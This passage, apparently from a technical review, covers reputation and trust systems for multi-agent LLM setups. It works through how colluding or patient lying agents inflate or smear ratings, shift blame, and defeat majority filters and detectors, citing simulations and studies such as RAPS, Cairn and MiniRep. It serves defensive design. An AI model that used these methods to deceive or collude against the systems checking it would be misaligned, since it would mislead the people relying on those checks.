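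### What counts as one unit of evidence

A unit of evidence is one outcome that O accepts as a success or a failure. Outcomes can come from four sources, listed here from the easiest to check to the hardest:

1. A test result. O can rerun the test. To test a reviewer, O can plant a known bug in a program and see whether the reviewer finds it.
2. A human verdict. O can ask a second expert, but this is slow and the two may disagree.
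3. Another model's grade. A second grade is cheap, but if it comes from the same model it will often repeat the same mistake.
4. The agent's own claim. O has nothing to check unless the agent supplies details, such as a log of its work.

The easiest evidence to check is not always the most informative. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes ranking checks by how much they reveal and how well they resist manipulation. It ranks static analysis, which examines code without running it, below automated tests, and both below adversarial review, in which an expert tries to break the work. O can rerun a test suite in minutes, but an expert may find flaws that the suite doesn't test for.

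An agent's confidence in its own work is weak evidence. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that confidently writes incorrect code, which then fails a test. Grades from other models can also be poor. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a set of more than 20,000 messages between agents, in which each bad message violated exactly one of six standards, such as factual accuracy or relevance. GPT-4o's ratings of these messages often failed to separate good from bad. Classifiers that used a model's internal attention patterns did better, although they had the advantage of being trained on messages from the same set. A model may also favour work by related models.

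O can still use an imperfect grader if it knows the grader's error rates. Suppose a grader passes 95 per cent of correct reviews and 30 per cent of faulty ones. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time will pass 82 per cent of the time, and one that is right half the time will pass 62.5 per cent of the time. O can estimate an agent's accuracy by subtracting 0.3 from its pass rate and dividing by 0.65. This estimate is noisier than one based on error-free verdicts, so for the better agent each grade provides slightly less than half as much information as an error-free verdict.

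A reviewer's score also depends on the mix of test cases. If 90 per cent of the programs B submitted had no bugs, a reviewer that approved everything would have a 15 per cent chance of getting all 18 right. If half the programs had bugs, the chance would be about one in 260,000. O should therefore count results on programs with bugs and programs without bugs separately.

Some outcomes also change later, for example when someone finds a bug months after X approved the code. Chishti and colleagues propose storing each outcome as a separate record that lists the agent, task, type of check, result, strength of the check and time, with a field for later disputes or reversals. This lets O correct a single outcome and recalculate the opinion.

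### Separate records for separate tasks

Chishti and colleagues use a hypothetical audit of a program that controls $10 million to show why one overall score is risky. One candidate agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92 per cent success, and ten security audits that only automated scanners checked. A newer one has completed 50 debugging tasks with 88 per cent success, and 30 security audits, checked by experts, with 85 per cent success.

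If O pools all of the newer agent's tasks, that agent has a projected probability of 0.86. The experienced debugger has a projected probability of 0.92 from debugging alone, so O would choose the debugger. If O counts only audits that experts checked, the newer agent has the opinion (0.80, 0.14, 0.06) and a projected probability of 0.83, while the debugger has a vacuous opinion and a projected probability of 0.5.

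Keeping separate records leaves less evidence in each one. If B's 18 reviews of X covered three programming languages equally, each language would have six reviews, and u would rise from 0.1 to 0.25. O could instead count related work at a reduced rate. If each counted as a quarter of a unit, 18 successful Python reviews would add 4.5 units to X's record in C, giving P = 0.85 and u = 0.31. The quarter-unit rate is a guess until O measures how well success in one language predicts success in the other.

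### Forgetting and version changes

Written as a formula, the beta reputation system's forgetting factor λ updates the counts after each new outcome:

r_new = λ·r_old + r_latest and s_new = λ·s_old + s_latest

With λ = 0.9, an outcome loses about half its weight after seven more outcomes. X's 18 successes would then count as 8.5, so P would be 0.90 and u would be 0.19. If someone then replaced the model behind X with one that fails every review, O's estimate would drop below 0.5 after six failures, compared with 19 without forgetting. Forgetting also leaves O more uncertain about agents that haven't changed.

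Evidence can also age while an agent is idle. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) multiplies both parameters of the Beta distribution by e^(−δt), where t is the time since the agent was last active and δ is 0.01 per round. An inactive agent keeps its score, because both parameters shrink by the same factor, but the score rests on less evidence. In subjective logic, only r and s would shrink, while the two notional starting observations would stay the same. An agent with eight successes and no failures would therefore fall from 0.9 to 0.80 after 100 idle rounds and continue towards the base rate. Shrinking only r and s is more cautious if idle agents may have changed.

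Forgetting adjusts too slowly when someone replaces an agent's model, so O should also record which model, prompt and tools produced each outcome. Chishti and colleagues' format does not include these details. When one of them changes, O can run the same private tests on the old and new versions. If the results are similar, O can carry over part of the old evidence. Carrying over half of X's 18 successes would give P = 0.91 and u = 0.18. If the results differ or O can't compare the versions, it should start again from the base rate. Some providers may change a model without announcing it, so O should also repeat the tests on a schedule.

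The same applies to second-hand evidence. B's report about X loses value if X has since changed, and O's record of eight confirmed reports from B loses value if B has changed. Reports should therefore give the version and the dates of the tests.

### From an opinion to a decision

O weighs the gain G from a correct review against the loss L from a faulty one, which amounts to setting a threshold of L/(G + L) for P. The threshold is 0.8 when the loss is four times the gain and 0.99 when it is 99 times the gain.

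With a base rate of 0.5, a high threshold on P also limits u, because P cannot exceed 1 − u/2. An agent with P = 0.95 therefore has an uncertainty of at most 0.1. A high base rate weakens this limit. If a = 0.9, an agent with two successes and no failures already has P = 0.95, although its uncertainty is 0.5. O then needs a separate upper limit on u, which it should lower as the stakes rise.

O can also reduce how much it stands to lose. Suppose the loss from a faulty review is 19 times the gain, but an automatic check catches three quarters of faulty reviews before they do harm. If we ignore the resources the check uses, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.83. X, with P = 0.86, would then qualify. Chishti and colleagues also propose using reputation to decide how much data an agent may access and how large a deposit it must risk. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of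 AI Agents* suggests using its scores to decide whether to accept an agent's work, send it to a human or check it further.

O may need to treat two agents differently even if they have the same P. From B's report, O has the opinion (0.72, 0, 0.28) about X. Suppose O has also checked 98 reviews by agent Y and found 85 correct. O's opinion about Y is then (0.85, 0.13, 0.02).

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
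| Projected probability | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Uncertainty | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the true success rate is below 0.8 | 25% | 5% |
| P after ten correct trial reviews | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Y is the safer choice if O must commit to one agent for a long project, but O may do better by testing X if it can run trials first. For example, O could give X ten trial reviews, hire X if it makes no more than one mistake, and otherwise hire Y. Under the Beta distribution, X has a 63 per cent chance of passing. The agent O hires would have an expected success rate of 0.90, so O can expect about ten errors in the next 100 reviews instead of 14.

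The trial helps more if B's report is either genuine, with probability 0.8, or worthless, because it then helps O find out which. If O hired whichever agent looked better after the trial, the expected number of errors would fall to about seven. O would learn little from ten trial reviews of Y, because Y's record is already long.

### Peer ratings in problem-solving teams

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPS, a system that uses beta ratings to decide which agents receive messages. Each agent has a "watchdog", a language model that judges whether other agents' messages are useful or contain errors. A higher rating means more misbehaviour. Ratings start at 0.5, and past evidence decays by a factor of 0.9. An agent stops receiving messages when its rating reaches 0.7. Before any witness reports are counted, one bad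 message raises a new agent's rating to 0.68, and a second raises it to 0.77, which excludes the agent.

An agent can also ask witnesses for their ratings of a third agent. It compares each rating with its own, accounting for the uncertainty of both, and lowers its trust in witnesses whose ratings differ too much. It accepts a witness's evidence if it trusts the witness or if the rating is close enough to its own. It then multiplies the evidence by a fixed fraction and adds the result to its own record. This resembles the evidence scaling of Škorić and colleagues, except that the fraction doesn't depend on how much the agent trusts the witness. If an agent asks the same witness repeatedly, the rule can count the same observations more than once.

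With five agents running on the same commercial model, RAPS averaged 90.0 per cent on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, compared with 88.0 per cent for G-Designer, the best competing method. Li and colleagues then told some agents to lie and repeated the general-knowledge test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for RAPS and for a method in which agents debate their answers.

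| Honest and lying agents | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 88.2 | 86.9 | 85.0 |
| 4 and 1 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 78.4 |
| 3 and 2 | 84.3 | 69.3 | 62.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 83.0 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| 5 and 5 | 86.3 | 53.6 | 47.7 |

On the 153-question test, the reputation system added only two correct answers when there were no liars, but 76 when three of the five agents were liars. The liars followed a fixed instruction to lie, so they did not first earn a good reputation, and they had no instruction to coordinate.

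Li and colleagues acknowledge that RAPS is vulnerable until it has collected enough evidence. Their published algorithm resets all ratings for each question, and the standard setup allows only five rounds of messages. If the experiments worked the same way, most of the gain probably came from the watchdogs' ability to recognise wrong answers, since no agent had time to build a long record. Agents in RAPS also rewrite their own prompts as they work. An orchestrator that started a new record after every prompt change would never learn anything about them, so it should start one only when someone changes an agent's original instructions.

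*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses scores from other agents but not a beta model. Each agent proposes a solution, and the others score it. Scores from agents with better reputations count more, with weights proportional to e^R, where R is the rater's reputation between 0 and 1. An agent gains reputation if its weighted score meets a threshold and loses some if it doesn't.

These weights do little to limit bad raters' influence. A rater with a reputation of 0.1 still has 45 per cent of the weight of one with 0.9. DRF also uses one reputation for both solving tasks and judging solutions, so it does not separate functional from referral trust.

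To choose agents for a task, DRF considers reputation and cost, and adds a bonus for agents it has rarely used:

bonus = √(2·ln(N)/n)

N is the total number of selections so far, and n is the number of times this agent was selected. After 30 selections, an agent chosen three times gets a bonus of 1.51 and one chosen 15 times gets 0.67. This difference is large compared with reputations, which run from 0 to 1, so DRF tries many different agents at first. The bonus has the same purpose as O's trial reviews.

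Lou and colleagues tested DRF with DeepSeek-R1 agents prompted to perform at low, medium or high ability. DRF chose three agents from pools of different sizes, and they measured the percentage of HumanEval programming problems solved at the first attempt. The strongest baseline, DyLAN, also selects agents through mutual ratings. They repeated the comparison on logic puzzles with five agents per task.

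| Agents available | Programming: DRF | Programming: DyLAN | Logic: DRF | Logic: DyLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84.3 | 80.2 | 64.6 | 62.5 |
| 12 | 86.5 | 83.1 | 65.9 | 64.4 |
| 18 | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.5 | 66.2 |

DRF also cost less on average, using simulated prices. The comparison does not separate the effect of weighting raters from that of choosing better agents. The published grading prompt does not specify an ability level, so the weak solvers may have been good graders. In that case, weighting raters by their record as solvers would have corrected little.

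Two of DRF's published formulas also appear to contain errors. The penalty for poor work is proportional to the agent's score, so an agent that scores zero loses no reputation, although Lou and colleagues say that lower scores should bring larger penalties. The selection formula adds an agent's cost, which would favour expensive agents. Both formulas would need correcting before DRF is reused.

### Reputation as voting weight

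Johnson uses reputation to weight votes on whether to add material to a shared knowledge base. Each agent's weight combines its beta score r with its EigenTrust score t:

weight = γ·r + (1 − γ)·t

Since EigenTrust scores are shares of a fixed total, the average among 100 agents is only 0.01. If γ is 0.5, an agent with five times the average share gets only 0.02 more weight than one with the average share, while raising its beta score from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.1. EigenTrust will therefore have little influence unless the system rescales the shares. New agents have a fixed minimum weight and must build a record before they can review other agents' material.

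Johnson's simulation used 100 agents scripted in Python, not language models. Some voted honestly, while others approved everything, copied respected voters, manipulated votes or built up trust before exploiting it. Each run had 1,000 items, half of them good. The table shows the fraction of accepted items that were good, averaged over 30 runs.

| System | 40% honest agents | 25% honest agents |
|---|---|---|
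| Full system | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Full system without reputation | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Full system with visible votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |

Reputation helped more when fewer agents were honest, but hiding votes until everyone had voted helped most in both cases. The size of that benefit depends on how many agents Johnson programmed to copy others in his simulation. Hiding votes might also help real language models, because research cited in *Σ-Mem* (2026) found that they can abandon correct answers under peer pressure.

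Agents in the simulation mostly gained reputation by voting with the weighted majority, whether or not it was right, so an honest minority could lose influence. Johnson partly corrects this by penalising everyone who approved an item that is later removed through a dispute. He admits that his argument for why honest agents come to dominate is circular, because it assumes they already have most of the voting weight.

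For independent voters who are equally good at recognising good and bad items, Bayes' rule gives each vote a weight of ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that the voter is right. A voter with P = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and one with P = 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, so one strong voter outweighs five weak ones. If the weight were P itself, two weak voters could outvote the strong one. Under the Bayesian formula, an agent with a vacuous opinion and a base rate of 0.5 has P = 0.5, so its vote has a weight of zero until it has a record.

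### Identifying a saboteur without reaching a deal

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models benefit from beta scores in negotiations. Five agents had to agree on a project with five issues, such as budget and location. A deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted no agreement. The same agents played 20 games in a row with different private preferences, and every game had at least one deal acceptable to all four honest agents.

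After each game, the models counted good and bad conduct, and a program calculated the scores. For example, keeping a commitment counted as good, while demanding an option and then rejecting it without explanation counted as bad. Rejecting a deal or bargaining firmly did not by itself count as bad. The program divided each game's counts by their total, so even a game with a long transcript could add no more than one unit of evidence. It also multiplied older evidence by 0.9.

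Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast. In games with two honest agents who bargained hard, the beta method gave the saboteur the lowest score in 89.5 to 95.4 per cent of assessments. Two other methods, in which the model itself scored the agents, did better with one model and worse with the other. When the models chose their own criteria, for example, Gemini identified the saboteur about 98 per cent of the time, but Grok did so only 75 to 89 per cent of the time.

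The saboteur still had a beta score of 0.42 to 0.51 because the models reported little bad conduct. Honest agents scored 0.75 to 0.80, so ranking the agents would have found the saboteur, but a rule that excluded agents below 0.4 would often have missed it. The program also gave the negotiating models only the scores, without the evidence behind them, so they couldn't tell whether a score near 0.5 meant mixed conduct or very little evidence.

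The table shows the percentage of games with the beta method that ended in a deal. "Guidance" means the prompt explained how to use the scores when proposing and voting.

| Model and honest hard bargainers | No scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two | 41.5 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| Grok, one | 45.5 | 35.5 | 68.5 |
| Gemini, two | 47.0 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| Gemini, one | 36.5 | 45.0 | 46.0 |

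Scores alone never produced a statistically significant improvement. With both scores and guidance, Grok gained 23 points in games with one hard bargainer. Guidance helped much less without useful scores. Grok reached 49.0 per cent when every score was fixed at 0.5, and 55.5 per cent with random scores.

Sarker and colleagues define the "trust–agreement gap" as the difference between a model's agreement rate and the best rate it could achieve with the same scores under any instructions for using them. They can't calculate the best rate, so they estimate a minimum for the gap by giving the scores Grok had formed without guidance to Grok agents with guidance. In games with one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5 to 66.0 per cent, so the gap is at least 30.5 points, and better use of the same scores would have avoided nearly half the failures.

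The voting rule explains much of the problem. Since the saboteur usually rejects deals, one more rejection is enough to block one. In games with two hard bargainers, about 90 per cent of Gemini's failures with trust scores included an honest proposal that every honest agent could have accepted but that one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected. That hard bargainer usually knew whom to distrust, but recognised in only 0.8 per cent of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. Seeing a score of 0.45 for the saboteur did not lead it to stop holding out. An orchestrator can avoid part of this problem by having a program apply its thresholds or calculate the likely votes, instead of giving a model the scores and relying on it to work out the consequences.

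### Has anyone tested full subjective logic?

A literature search up to early December 2026 found no test in which language-model agents discounted each other's reports about other agents and then fused the results with subjective logic. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) comes closest, using subjective logic and Dempster–Shafer rules to regulate whom language models listen to in a debate. Each model divides its belief among the other debaters and keeps the rest as uncertainty. These numbers describe whom the model prefers to consult and are not separate opinions about each debater's reliability. The method also does not discount one debater's report about another.

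*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) uses both discounting and cumulative fusion, but applies them to labels from annotators. *CRiDiT* (2026) represents human trust in an AI system as an opinion, and *EviRank* (2026) combines three kinds of evidence within a language model's ranking of items.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Audit Risk Assessment with Explicit Uncertainty* (2026) combines the judgements of three agents with Dempster's rule, but it calculates uncertainty from how close each agent's probability is to 0.5. An agent with 49 successes and 49 failures would therefore have the maximum uncertainty of 1, whereas subjective logic would give it 0.02.

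The beta-model experiments support one part of subjective logic. The negotiation study shows that counts supplied by language models can separate a saboteur from honest agents using the beta score, which equals subjective logic's projected probability when the base rate is 0.5. The study does not test discounting or fusion, because each agent used only its own observations. RAPS combines reports, but Li and colleagues removed the whole reputation system in their comparison, so the separate effect of witness reports is unknown. No experiment on the four systems tests whether an agent makes better decisions when it knows the uncertainty u as well as the projected probability P.

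A direct test would need reporters with known error rates, as in the simulations by Cerutti and colleagues, but with language models writing the reports. It would compare discounted reports with undiscounted ones and with the receiver's own observations alone. It would also check whether estimates with high uncertainty are wrong more often, and whether agents choose better when they receive u as well as P.

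## Collusion among reporting agents

Collusion is coordinated false reporting by agents that may be separate and established. (One party posing as many agents is a different problem, because new identities usually start without a record.) Suppose X's developer has an arrangement with B and C, each of which has eight confirmed reports and none refuted. The group can mislead O in three ways:

- **False praise**, also called ballot stuffing. B and C each claim that X completed 18 reviews correctly. O's estimate for X rises to 0.92, whatever X's real quality.
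- **False blame**, also called bad-mouthing. B and C each claim that X's rival Y failed 18 reviews. Even with O's own record of 98 checked reviews, its estimate for Y falls from 0.86 to 0.78.
- **Mutual praise.** B and C vouch for each other as reporters. Under the 2001 discounting rule this achieves nothing if O trusts neither of them. If O trusts only B, however, B can lend its standing to C. Should O then treat their reports on X as independent, the two could pass on almost 16 units of evidence instead of 8.

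False praise and false blame are effective in combination. If O requires an estimate of at least 0.8, the group's reports would make it reject Y and hire X.

### Honest until trusted

A reporter's record limits how much evidence one of its reports can pass on, so a patient liar reports honestly until the limit is high. Suppose X gets only half its reviews right, and B claims to have seen X succeed 1,000 times. If eight of B's earlier reports have been confirmed, the claim gives O 7.9 units of evidence and an estimate of 0.90 for X's reliability. If X then alternates between correct and faulty reviews, starting with a correct one, O's estimate drops below 0.8 after four reviews.

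If B had first built up 50 confirmed reports, the same lie would give O 47.5 units and an estimate of 0.98. O would then receive 15 faulty reviews before its estimate fell below 0.8. Ten colluders with only eight confirmed reports each would together give O 79 units, and O would receive 26 faulty reviews.

A lie is easier to expose when it claims more successes. If B really had seen 1,000 successes, the chance of two or more failures in X's next four reviews would be about one in 84,000. If B had claimed only 18, the chance would be about 2.4 per cent, so O would be less confident in calling the report false. O would still receive 5.1 units of evidence from the smaller lie.

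B can also lie about many agents at once. If O checks one report in ten, chosen at random, an average of nine false reports will get through before O catches one. At 5.1 units each, they add up to 46 units of false evidence about nine agents. If O has stored B's reports separately from its trust in B, it can limit the damage afterwards by discounting the nine reports again with the refuted report counted against B. This reduces each to 3.8 units, which is still too much weight for reports from an agent that has just been lying, so O would do better to set aside every report B has made since its last confirmed one.

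The table shows how refuted reports lower the most that B can pass on about one agent.

| Refuted reports | Limit with 8 confirmed | Limit with 50 confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 units | 50 units |
| 1 | 5.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 8.3 |

An agent's first refuted report cuts its limit by a third, and the second brings the total cut to half, however long its record is. An agent with 50 confirmed reports can therefore be caught lying ten times and still have more influence than B had at the start. An agent can also repair its record with more confirmed reports. Four for every refuted one keep the limit at 8 units or above, so an agent can lie in a fifth of its reports indefinitely.

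A forgetting factor makes it harder for reporters to accumulate trust. With λ = 0.9, no reporter's limit can exceed 10 units. But O then forgets lies too. One refuted report would lower the limit from 10 to 6, and seven honest ones would raise it to 7.7. O could avoid this by letting confirmed reports fade faster than refuted ones.

### Removing reports far from the majority

O might hope to spot false reports before acting on them. Andrew Whitby, Jøsang and Jadwiga Indulska proposed a filter for the beta reputation system in 2004 that compares each report with the total. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, describe how it works:

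1. Add up all the reports on an agent and calculate its overall score.
2. For each reporter, work out the Beta distribution that its report alone would justify, and mark a low and a high percentile, such as the 1st and the 99th.
3. If the overall score falls outside that range, discard the report as unfair.

Suppose X is excellent, and four honest agents each report 18 successes while one liar reports 18 failures. The overall score is 73/92, or 0.79. Each honest report's range is 0.785 to 0.999, which just includes the score. The liar's range ends at 0.215, so the filter correctly discards its report.

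With three honest agents and one liar, the score is 0.74, which falls outside every agent's range, so the filter discards all four reports. For reports of this length, the filter therefore starts to fail when somewhere between 20 and 25 per cent of agents are liars. Shorter reports have wider ranges, which causes a different failure. If each agent had reported on only four reviews and half the agents were lying, a score of 0.5 would be inside every range and the filter would remove no reports.

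With one honest agent and four liars, the score is 0.21, which is inside the liars' range. The filter therefore discards the honest report, which lowers the estimate for X from 0.21 to 0.01, so O would have been slightly better off without the filter. The filter treats distance from the total as evidence of dishonesty, and whoever supplies most of the evidence determines the total. If O also lowered its trust in agents whose reports it had discarded, the honest agent would have less influence next time.

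Zhang and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated market with 90 buyers and six sellers over 60 days, varying the share of dishonest buyers from 20 to 80 per cent. At 50 per cent, it identified liars about as well as random guessing, and above that it did much worse. In a 120-day run at 50 per cent, it eventually labelled almost every buyer dishonest. It also made mistakes when most buyers were honest. After 500 good ratings and no bad ones, a seller's score was so close to 1 that it lay outside the range for an honest buyer who had given only one to three good ratings.

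### Lowering trust in sources that conflict

A second defence keeps every report but lowers O's trust in reporters that contradict each other. In 2015, Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, defined it for two sources. O first discounts both reports, here with the probability-based rule. It measures the degree of conflict (DC) much as Habib and colleagues do, but with the projected probabilities of the discounted opinions in place of average ratings:

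DC = |P₁ − P₂| · (1 − u₁) · (1 − u₂)

Next, O divides the blame, with the more uncertain opinion receiving the larger share. The first source's share is

RF₁ = u₁/(u₁ + u₂)

and the second source's share is the remainder. Finally, O multiplies its belief and uncertainty about each source by 1 − RF·DC and moves what it has removed into disbelief.

Suppose B reports 18 successes for X and C reports 18 failures. The discounted opinions are (0.81, 0, 0.19) and (0, 0.81, 0.19), and their degree of conflict (DC) is 0.53. Each source receives half the blame, so O's trust in the honest agent and O's trust in the liar both change from (0.8, 0, 0.2) to (0.59, 0.27, 0.15), and the projected probability of each falls from 0.9 to 0.66.

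A liar can shift the blame by exaggerating. If C claimed 1,000 failures, its opinion would be less uncertain than B's, and the projected trust in B would fall to 0.54 but the trust in C only to 0.70. O could extend the method to larger groups by applying the reduction for every conflicting pair. Two honest agents facing one such liar would then each have a trust of 0.54, slightly below the liar's 0.55, so the method can fail even when only a third of the reporters are liars. Without exaggeration, honest agents lose more trust than the liars once they are in the minority. With one honest agent and three liars, trust in the honest agent would fall to 0.36, but trust in each liar only to 0.66.

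Jøsang and colleagues tested whether the method lowers trust in the right source. They simulated pairs of advisors with hidden accuracy rates and measured the correlation between the error in one advisor's information and how much the method revised trust in that advisor. The correlation was 0.33 for randomly chosen pairs. When an advisor that was right 10 per cent of the time was paired with one that was right 90 per cent of the time, the correlation was 0.77 for the bad advisor and −0.05 for the good one, so revisions to trust in the good advisor were slightly counterproductive. The simulated advisors did not coordinate. A colluding group can supply several sources that agree, so O would know less about real colluders than these averages suggest.

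### Checking reports against O's own outcomes

O can avoid depending on the majority by comparing reports with what it later observes. TRAVOS, a model that Luke Teacy and colleagues designed for software agents, divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal bins and compares a new report only with the reporter's earlier reports in the same bin. It then checks how O's dealings turned out when O acted on those earlier reports. The less the outcomes matched the reports, the more TRAVOS reduces the new report's influence.

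Suppose B gives X a score of 0.95. O has acted on B's scores between 0.8 and 1 ten times before, and six of those times went well. The accuracy of B's high praise is then (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.58. O tracks B's criticism in separate bins, so it can still believe that criticism. The standard discounting rules do not allow this.

With this method, O could identify nine liars among ten reporters if it had checked enough reports from each. The method has no fixed share of liars at which it fails, but it does fail when O has little experience. In the simulated market, with 30 per cent of buyers dishonest, TRAVOS did much worse than the majority filter for the first ten days. The method also assumes that the agents under review behave consistently. When sellers changed once from honest to dishonest, TRAVOS's ability to detect lying buyers fell almost to chance, because honest praise from before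 the change now looked false. O would make the same mistake if someone replaced the model behind X after B's report.

Zhang and colleagues obtained the best results with their own method, which combines both sources of evidence, relying on agreement with other raters while a buyer has little experience and on the buyer's own outcomes later. Its performance dipped when 40 per cent of buyers were dishonest, because it still gave weight to the misleading public ratings. The researchers tuned its weighting and TRAVOS's number of bins to give the best results in the experiment but used the recommended settings for the majority filter, so the comparison somewhat favours their method and TRAVOS.

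None of these methods stops the first betrayal by an agent with a perfect record. Its earlier reports were accurate, so O can only limit how much it risks on any one report.

### How much information survives

Majority filters fail once half the reporters lie, but the reports still contain useful information. In *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015) calculated how much a receiver can learn when liars try to make their reports as uninformative as possible.

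Suppose a reporter has seen n reviews, of which anywhere from 0 to n could be successes. The receiver initially considers these n + 1 possible tallies equally likely. The reporter is honest with probability p and otherwise chooses what to say strategically. Wang and colleagues prove that the report can be completely uninformative only if p is at most 1/(n + 1). For 18 reviews, that limit is 1/19, or about 5 per cent.

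This is because a liar can hide the true tally behind any of n false ones. It does best by choosing each false tally equally often, so each appears with probability (1 − p)/n. As long as p is larger than this, the reported tally is more likely than any other to be the true one. If p is below 1/(n + 1), a liar that never told the truth would reveal that it had not seen the tally it reported. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a game that uses only an ace, a king and a queen. If Bob always lies about his card and says he has the queen, an opponent who holds the king knows that he has the ace, so Bob must sometimes tell the truth to avoid giving anything away.

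Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. When p is at least 1/(n + 1), the least information that a report can contain about the true tally is

log₂(n + 1) + p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/n)

| Honest reporters | Least information in a report on 18 reviews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.25 bits |
| 80% | 2.69 |
| 50% | 1.16 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0 |

The best lie depends on whether the liar wants to hide X's success rate or the exact tally. In an example with two reviews and p = 2/3, a liar that saw two failures hides the rate better by claiming two successes 71 per cent of the time and one success 29 per cent of the time. A large lie hides the rate better than a small one because neighbouring tallies suggest similar rates.

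These results apply to liars that act independently. *Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks*, by Wang, Muller and colleagues, extends the analysis to groups that collude. In an example with 100 raters, each holds a good or bad opinion with equal probability, so honest ratings would provide 100 bits of information. The receiver knows how many raters collude but not which ones. If the colluders always give praise, the ratings provide 61 bits when 20 raters collude and 11 bits when 80 do.

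They also compared praise with reversing every rating and concluded that praise is the stronger attack. For ten honest raters and 20 colluders, they calculated that 6.8 bits of information survive praise and 22.5 survive reversal. The second figure appears to come from subtracting a base-10 logarithm from a total in bits. In their model, reversal leaves m − log₂ C(m, k) bits, where m is the number of raters, k the number of colluders and C(m, k) the number of possible groups of colluders. This gives 5.2 bits for the 30 raters, so reversal hides slightly more than praise. The last column below shows the formula's results for 100 raters.

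| Colluders among 100 raters | Always praise | Reverse every rating |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61.1 bits | 31.1 bits |
| 40 | 39.7 | 6.5 |
| 60 | 23.7 | 6.5 |
| 80 | 10.8 | 31.1 |

Reversing ratings becomes less effective with 80 colluders because the receiver can assume that most ratings are the opposite of the truth. Wang and colleagues also consider groups that coordinate in any way, and argue that designers should test systems against the strongest such attack. The attacks they found in earlier experiments were weaker. *Information Theoretical Analysis of Unfair Rating Attacks under Subjectivity*, by Wang, Muller and colleagues, later applied the approach to ratings that are partly a matter of opinion.

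To use the surviving information, O would need to know roughly how many agents lie and how they choose their lies. Adding up the agents' evidence does not recover that information. If 80 of 100 agents falsely praise X, cumulative fusion gives O a high estimate of X's reliability with very low uncertainty.

### Cairn: pooled ratings under attack

In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) describe tests they ran in September 2026 of a beta model against several kinds of dishonest agent. Their platform, Cairn, lets AI agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. A rating loses half its weight every three days. Scores based on few ratings stay close to 0.5, so a single rating of zero lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458, but ten at once would lower it to 0.18.

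The experiment simulated agents that chose a peer, gave it a task and rated the result. Faulty agents answered correctly at a fixed rate, and persistent liars always answered wrongly, but both gave honest ratings. Slanderers also answered wrongly and rated everyone zero. Colluders answered correctly only for members of their group, gave each other full marks and rated outsiders zero. Camouflaged agents answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. Chard and colleagues averaged the results over 100 random runs.

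For faulty agents, the final scores differed from the true accuracy by 0.017 on average. Cairn detected colluders while they were a minority, but its detection rate fell sharply once they made up half or more of the agents. Slander caused almost no false accusations against honest agents when slanderers were few, but the system failed almost completely as they approached half the population. Cairn caught 95 per cent of camouflaged agents within the simulated period and the rest in longer runs. Because old ratings fade, a caught agent gradually regained a neutral score, received work again, failed and was caught again.

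The detection of liars also depended on how agents chose their peers. Chard and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which is 1 if a system finds every liar and accuses nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose peers at random and 0.94 when they favoured peers with high scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only peers above a fixed score and confidence level, because agents below the cut-off received no work and so produced no new evidence. O should therefore keep sending a few low-risk tasks to agents it distrusts and checking some of their reports.

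Cairn gives all ratings equal weight regardless of how accurate the rater has been, so it has no referral trust. This probably explains why its results depend on which agents are in the majority. The camouflaged agents betrayed the users of their work but rated others truthfully, so the experiment did not test agents that earn trust as reporters and then lie.

### MiniRep: betrayal in a group of language models

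In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of betrayal with language models, although their agents vote on answers instead of reporting on each other. Several agents answer the same question, and the system weights their answers by past performance. In one example, three malicious agents with high reputations give the same wrong answer to a geometry problem, and seven honest agents give the right one. The wrong answer wins if the three have more total weight than the seven. Even under the Bayesian formula for voting weights, three agents with P = 0.9 would outvote seven with P = 0.7.

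MiniRep also examines the current answer before it relies on reputation:

1. It scores each answer by its agreement with the others and by the judgement of a small language model that checks whether it seems correct. A second program looks for signs of manipulation.
2. It reduces the weight of agents whose current answers look poor or suspicious, and limits the total weight of agents that run on the same model.
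3. It selects seven of the ten agents and combines their answers.
4. It updates every agent's reputation, recording suspicious behaviour separately from quality.

Three of the ten agents were malicious. Depending on the attack, they gave the same wrong answer, supported a shared wrong answer with different arguments, slightly changed correct answers, or behaved honestly at first and lied later. Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including beta reputation and EigenTrust, on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct results for MiniRep and the best competing method in each case.

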